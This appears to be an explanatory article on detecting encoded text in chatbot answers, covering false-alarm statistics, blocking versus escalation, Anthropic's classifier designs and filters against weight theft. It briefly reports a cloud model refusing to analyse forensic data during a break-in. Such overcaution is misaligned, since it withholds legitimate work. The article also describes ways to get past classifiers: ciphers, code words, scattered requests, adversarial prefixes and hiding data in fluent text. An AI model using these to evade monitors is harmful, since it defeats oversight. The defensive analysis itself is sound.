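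A detector's overall false-alarm rate is the average of its rates on each kind of content, weighted by that kind's share of traffic. Suppose a detector flags 2% of ordinary conversations with code and 0.1% of all others. Testing it only on prose would give an estimate of 0.1%, but if 18.4% of conversations contain code, the overall rate is about 0.45%. More than 80% of the false alarms would then affect people who asked for code.

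The overall rate can also hide a complete failure for a small group. If one answer in 100,000 is in Santali and the detector flags all of them, the overall rate rises by only 0.001 percentage points, but the filter blocks every answer in Santali. The same would happen to answers in Odia and Shan without the script correction, and answers in Mizo might often be flagged even with it.

### Measuring a false-alarm rate

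An engineer therefore needs a separate sample of ordinary answers for each kind of content, including each language or group of similar languages. A mixed sample isn't enough because it can hide a high false-alarm rate on one kind. If 1% of a 6,000-answer sample consists of logs, a detector that flags one log in 30 could easily raise no more than two alarms on those 60 logs.

The required sample size follows from a short calculation. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent texts is

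(1 − p)^n

If the true alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in n texts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. So after no alarms in n texts, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

| Clean texts with no alarm | The rate is probably below |
|---|---|
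| 50 | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

Showing that the rate is below 0.05% thus takes about 6,000 clean texts of each type with no alarms, or 60,000 for ten types. If one text sets off the detector, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the engineer needs about 9,500 texts to support the same claim. High rates take far fewer texts to measure. If 25 of 500 numeric tables set off the detector, the rate is about 5%, give or take 2 points, which is enough to reject the threshold.

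The formula assumes that the texts are independent. Six thousand windows from a dozen long programs don't count as 6,000 texts, because one unusual pattern in a program can trigger alarms in many windows. Mishra's six alarms from one template address are an example. The engineer should also choose the threshold before the test, using other texts, or the measured rate will be too low.

The texts used to measure false alarms should be model answers, since people's prompts contain fewer tables and code blocks. Samples from real traffic have the right mix, but some may contain encoded text that a user requested, so a person has to read every flagged answer before counting it as a false alarm. For rare types of text, the engineer can ask the model for hundreds of different game records, log files or financial tables. This works less well for a language such as Santali, because a model that writes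 it badly produces text unlike what its speakers normally read.

### What is known for each kind of content

The only measured false alarms in the table come from secret scanners, which detect credentials, not encoded messages. The evidence for tables, logs, notation and other languages consists of token counts, predictability scores and worked examples, none of which gives a false-alarm rate for a detector of encoded text.

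| Content | Character statistics | Characters per token | Perplexity | Language identification | Measured false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable code | Entropy rarely fires | Close to the threshold | A lower limit can fire | Can give the wrong language | 0.034 per 1,000 lines for one secret scanner |
| Commit IDs, keys and Base64 images | Entropy or alphabet share fires | Fires | Fires in short windows | Unpredictable | No separate rate |
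| Minified JavaScript | Entropy often fires | Likely to fire | Not measured | Can give a rare language | About 12 per application for one secret scanner |
| Numeric tables and logs | Alphabet share can fire | Fires | Depends on the tokenizer | Little text to judge | None |
| Chess, chemical and protein strings | Depends on the notation | Fires on chess moves | Not measured | Not measured | None |
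| Languages in non-Latin scripts | Fires if the detector expects English letters | Often fires without the script correction | Fires with a small English-centred model | Good for common languages, poor for rare ones | None |
| Languages in Latin letters with little web text | Letter frequencies can fire | Can fire even with the script correction | Likely to fire with a small English-centred model | Often wrong | None |

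## Blocking an answer on a flag alone

If hardly any answers are encoded, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than correct flags. This matters most when a filter blocks whatever the detector flags, as Zychlinski and Kainan propose for prompts.

### How often a flag is right

Precision depends on three numbers. In the form that Caswell and colleagues use for language identification, it is

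precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

where x is the base rate (here, the share of all answers that are encoded), r is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The term xr is the share of answers that are encoded and flagged, and (1 − x)f is the share that are ordinary but flagged anyway.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is encoded and the detector catches 99% of these. Among a million answers, 100 are encoded and the detector flags 99 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, the rate inferred earlier for characters per token, it also flags about 8,000 ordinary answers, so one flag in 82 is right. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it flags about 500 ordinary answers, and one flag in six is right. Other base rates give these precisions:

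| Encoded answers | False-alarm rate 0.8% | False-alarm rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 56% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.12% | 1.9% |

When encoded answers are rare, precision (the share of flagged answers that are actually encoded) is roughly xr/f, where x is the share of all answers that are encoded, r is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If a detector already catches 99% of encoded answers, catching the rest would add almost nothing to precision, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would make precision up to ten times higher. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, and concludes that the false-alarm rate limits its performance.

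If one answer in 10,000 is encoded, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 91,000 for nine flags in ten to be right. By the rule of three, an engineer would need to test about 270,000 ordinary answers without a false alarm to show that the rate is that low.

Caswell and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a language identifier finds 99% of the web pages in some language and mislabels only 0.01% of other pages as being in it. If 10,000 of the web's 100 billion pages are in that language, the identifier collects 9,900 of them along with about 10 million others, so less than 0.1% of the pages it collects are in that language.

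A correctly flagged answer may also be harmless, such as a teacher's cipher puzzle. If one encoded answer in 20 were harmful (an invented figure), a filter with the 0.05% false-alarm rate would block about 120 answers for each harmful one it stopped. At a 0.8% rate, it would block about 1,600.

### How common encoded answers are

There seems to be no published count of encoded answers in chatbot traffic, so one in 10,000 is an assumption. The available evidence is about attackers, and mostly about their prompts. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's security research group, Talos, draws on prompt logs that attackers left behind when using AI tools. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding.

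The attackers usually claimed to have permission, saying that they owned the machines they were targeting or that the work was for a bug bounty (a programme that pays people for reporting security flaws). Some split a risky task across several sessions. One group gave its AI agents instructions in neutral verbs, so that each request looked innocent.

The logs are weak evidence about the base rate. Cisco Talos gives neither a rate nor the number of logs, and the logs cover prompts, not answers. The sample also leans towards careless people, since the hackers exposed the material by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). An attacker who can get help by claiming permission also has no reason to use a cipher.

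Other evidence suggests that some attackers do use encoding. The security company Bitsight monitored forums, code repositories and Telegram channels from July 2025 to July 2026 and saw users experimenting with obfuscation, but it gives no rate in its summary. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should prevent. Most came from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers. This count doesn't measure how often each method is used.

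*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test of Anthropic's filters, in which outside testers submitted 113 reports of attempted jailbreaks. The testers tried encodings, but the most successful attempts mainly involved rewording a harmful question to look harmless, or drawing out very long answers that earned marks from the automatic grader.

The base rate of encoded answers probably depends on the filter. Encoded answers will be rare where users can get an answer by claiming to have permission, and more common on subjects such as biological weapons, where companies run strong filters and attackers have a reason to hide what the model writes. A base rate measured before adding a filter may therefore be wrong afterwards.

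### The case for blocking

The user can often decode an answer that the filter can't, because the user chose the encoding, and the company can't take the answer back after delivering it. If a filter lets through answers it can't decode, an attacker only has to find an encoding that the model can write and the filter can't decode.

Blocking on a flag stops most text with changed alphabets, shifted letters or altered surfaces. It takes almost no compute, and few people need a page of prose that they can't read without a decoder.

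Another argument is that disguises make the model's answers worse. A company that blocks the easy schemes pushes attackers towards more elaborate ones, which tend to reduce accuracy more. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss as the fraction of a model's normal usefulness lost after a successful jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's GPQA Diamond score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in another, which are losses of 56% and 34% by this measure. The questions have four options, so the lower score isn't far above the 25% that guessing would give.

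More recent measurements weaken this argument. Zhu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested their 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths, using five sets of biology and other science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting lost only 7.7%.

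Stronger models decode better. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues checked, Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and models that decoded a question correctly were much more likely to answer it correctly.

Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance. Across all the models, they lowered scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning, and by 12.0% on the set that needs the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the average loss was 40%. Some complex ciphers got past Anthropic's filter in 52% to 92% of attempts, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

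Zhu and colleagues still advise against counting on this loss in a safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to release. They tested only Claude models, using harmless questions in place of harmful ones, but they expect the trend to hold elsewhere. If it does, the argument for blocking will have to depend more on the filter being unable to read the answer than on the attacker getting a bad one.

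### The case against blocking

Most flags would be wrong at any plausible base rate, and the false alarms would fall mainly on programmers and on people who write in languages other than English. In 2023, Jain and colleagues described a perplexity filter that dropped one harmless request in ten as untenable. Even at a rate of 0.8%, someone who gets 20 answers a day would have a 15% chance each day of losing at least one if the alarms fell evenly. Because they fall unevenly, a web developer might lose several answers in a day while most other users lose none.

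A wrong refusal can delay urgent work. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face in which the company's main cloud language model refused to analyse forensic data, delaying the response. An encoding detector didn't cause that refusal, but one could easily cause similar refusals, because evidence from a break-in is often full of hashes, logs and encoded commands, and so are the answers that explain it.

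A flag also doesn't show whether the output is harmful. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, nearly half of the ROT13 sessions that provider filters stopped were harmless.

Blocking does nothing about fluent concealment, which attackers already use. Besides the "food flavorings" code words, attackers in Cunningham and colleagues' tests used riddles and metaphors that made a dangerous subject read like a nature poem. Attackers can also target the filter instead of disguising the answer. The strongest jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues tested adds a machine-found string to the start of the request, which confuses the classifier while the model ignores it and answers the question directly. It got past Anthropic's filter 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. A detector that looks only at answers would find nothing unusual to flag.

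Blocking also gives attackers feedback. Someone who sees a refusal can change the scheme and try again until an answer comes through, or switch to another model. In the Talos logs, one attacker argued at length with a model that refused, then moved to one without safeguards, which complied.

An encoding detector may also be less useful alongside a strong harm filter. Zhu and colleagues tested other jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology prompts. Most of these, including most of the ciphers, almost never got past Anthropic's classifier, which sees both the request and the answer.

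Blocking on a flag alone makes much more sense in an application that never needs encoded text, such as a shop's help assistant that answers in two languages, than in a general assistant that writes programs and answers in dozens of languages. An engineer can set the threshold using the shop assistant's own answers, false alarms should be rare, and a customer whose answer is wrongly blocked can ask again or write to a person.

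### Responses between blocking and ignoring

Network security has the same dilemma. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when most are false, but a detector is useless if nobody acts on its alarms. It analyses policies that set a waiting time before acting on an alarm.

A flag multiplies the odds that a user is getting encoded answers by r/f, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is about 124 for rates of 99% and 0.8%. If one user in 10,000 is getting encoded answers, one flag raises the probability to about 1 in 82. A second flag would raise it to about 60% if it were independent of the first, but two flags on the same account rarely are. Someone who writes in Mizo or builds web pages will set off the detector repeatedly, so a different kind of check is more useful than a repeat of the same one.

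One such check is to ask the model to restate its answer in plain language and run the content filter on the restatement. Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they graded test results. They had a language model turn disguised answers, such as those in Base64, into plain English, then compared them with a list of harmful details.

A model that has already agreed to help an attacker might restate its answer dishonestly. A separate model that hasn't seen the conversation avoids this problem, though it may not be able to decode the answer. With a fixed scheme such as Base64 or a Caesar shift, a program can check the restatement by encoding it and comparing the result with the original answer. If they match, the filter has checked the same text the user would get by decoding the answer.

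The application can also allow encoding only where the user requested it. A Base64 string is normal in reply to a request for an icon, so this rule would prevent many false alarms with little effort. It wouldn't stop an attacker who requests the encoding, so the rule also has to limit which forms a user may ask for. Sharma and colleagues trained their request classifier to block attempts to set up a private code, or to disguise the answer so that nobody could understand it without seeing the request. Standard encodings such as Base64 don't need to be blocked, because the filter can decode them. An encoded answer that the user didn't request should be examined more closely, since instructions planted in a document could have caused it.

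Asking users why they want encoded text helps only if the application can verify the answer. Some models in the Talos logs would not test a company's systems without proof of authorisation, such as a link to a bug bounty programme. In many other sessions, an unsupported claim of authorisation was enough.

A third option is to hold the answer while a program tries to decode it. Trying Base64, hexadecimal, reversal and all 25 Caesar shifts takes a fraction of a second, and the content filter can then check any readable text that results. An image or a compressed file can be opened and checked as a file. Unlike the detector, this step relies on knowledge of particular schemes, but it runs only on the few answers that the detector has flagged.

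The remaining flags could go to human reviewers. At the 0.8% false-alarm rate, a million answers produce about 8,100 flags. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 270 hours, or a day's work for 34 people. At the 0.05% rate, it takes 20 hours. Reviewers can't read an unknown cipher any better than the filter can, but they can see what the user asked for. They would also read many private conversations, almost all of them innocent.

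### Escalation in Anthropic's filters

The best-documented system that escalates instead of blocking at once is the one protecting Anthropic's Claude models. Its classifiers look for harmful content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than for encoding, so their flag rates don't show how well an encoding detector would work.

The first version, by Sharma and colleagues, starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. A language model writes example requests and answers from the list, and the researchers vary them by translating, rewording and disguising them. They then train two classifiers on the results. One checks the request, including for private codes, and the other checks the answer at every token without seeing the request.

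In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of trying, no outside tester got a prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

The team then added many more examples of permitted content and reset the thresholds. The new version, which covered only chemical weapons, refused about 19 more conversations out of 5,000 than the unprotected model did (0.38 percentage points) and took 23.7% more compute to run. With the original, broader list of subjects, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

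Cunningham and colleagues published the second version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026, after testers had found two ways around the first. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across a longer text, for example as pieces of a computer program, and had the model put it back together. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example with the code words described earlier.

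The researchers replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with a single one that judges the request first, then reads the answer alongside the request, in batches, as the model writes. This made scattered requests easier to catch because the model often reassembles the pieces at the start of its answer, in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier had learned to block. It also made code words easier to catch because the request usually explains them. This design roughly halved the rate of serious weaknesses but cost 50% more to run.

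To reduce compute, the researchers put a classifier about a third of the size in front of the larger one. The small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one, and only the larger one can refuse. Since a false alarm in the first stage only leads to a second check, the researchers could set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

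In the final system, the probe described earlier replaces the small classifier and sends on about 5.5% of traffic. The decision on those exchanges combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the larger classifier. The four designs compare as follows:

| Design | Compute, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
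| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Part of that difference does not come from escalation, because their own rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that rebuild, the rate fell by about a third, and the two designs in between refused less than the final one. Compute fell much more, by nearly 97%. The weakness rates are based on small counts (one weakness in about 198,000 attempts for the final system), so the order of the last three designs could be due to chance.

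The same arrangement suits an encoding detector. A false-alarm rate of 0.8% is far too high for blocking, but it is small next to the 10% or 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's first stages send on. In an invented example, a million answers include 100 encoded ones, five of them harmful. The second stage catches 95% of the harmful answers it receives and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Blocking on the flag alone would stop about 8,100 answers to catch those five. Adding the second stage would reduce that to about 86 and still catch nearly all five.

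A second stage improves on blocking by the flag alone only if it can make sense of the answer, by decoding it or by judging the request. Otherwise its decision is a guess, and the system is in effect still blocking on the flag.

An encoding flag could also fill a gap in filters that first sort answers by subject. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a filter like this, in which a fast classifier picks out texts about biology and passes only those to a second classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier could easily miss an encoded answer about biology because the encoding hides the subject. Passing on answers that are flagged as encoded, along with those on sensitive subjects, would close the gap for a little extra compute.

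### When false alarms are cheap

False alarms matter much less if the aim is to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in its expensive training. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and a thief without physical access to the data centre has to send them out over the data centre's internet connection, perhaps disguised as ordinary chat answers. One proposal is to run a small reference model over all outgoing text and flag anything with high perplexity, since encoded weights would look like gibberish.

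If the weights take up 2 terabytes, an estimate for GPT-4, and the data centre lets out 1 gigabyte a day unchecked, stealing them takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If the filter instead passes everything that looks like language, and the company also lets out up to 100 megabytes a day of flagged text, a thief who hides the weights in the flagged text needs 20,000 days, or about 55 years, by which time nobody will want the model.

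The company can therefore tolerate many false alarms, because each one only uses up part of a daily allowance and the flagged answer still reaches the user. The check can even run later, on stored copies, so that nobody has to wait for it. An output filter for harm can't work this way, because a harmful answer might take up 5 kilobytes, and an allowance of 100 megabytes a day would let through 20,000 of them.

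One objection to a perplexity filter is that compression does the same job better. Text has low perplexity exactly when a language model can compress it well. The data centre could compress everything it sends with a small model and limit the volume, without setting a perplexity threshold. This limit would also apply to thieves who hide data in fluent text, which a perplexity filter passes. Anyone who controls how the model picks its words can store data in those choices, and the text will still read normally.

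The proposal's author agrees that compression would work, but argues that a filter would still help because it is easier to secure the one point where data leaves the building than every machine inside it. A filter at that point helps if the thief controls only some of the machines. The two measures can also be combined, with the filter running before the compression step. A thief who has to write fluent text can fit less data into each token. At a perplexity of 20, each token carries about 4.3 bits, so 2 terabytes would take about 3.7 trillion tokens.

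The objection seems right about the main point, because the limit on volume makes the theft slow. A filter without that limit would only force the thief to send more text. Adding a filter to the limit provides an extra layer of protection for little effort, and its false alarms do almost no harm.
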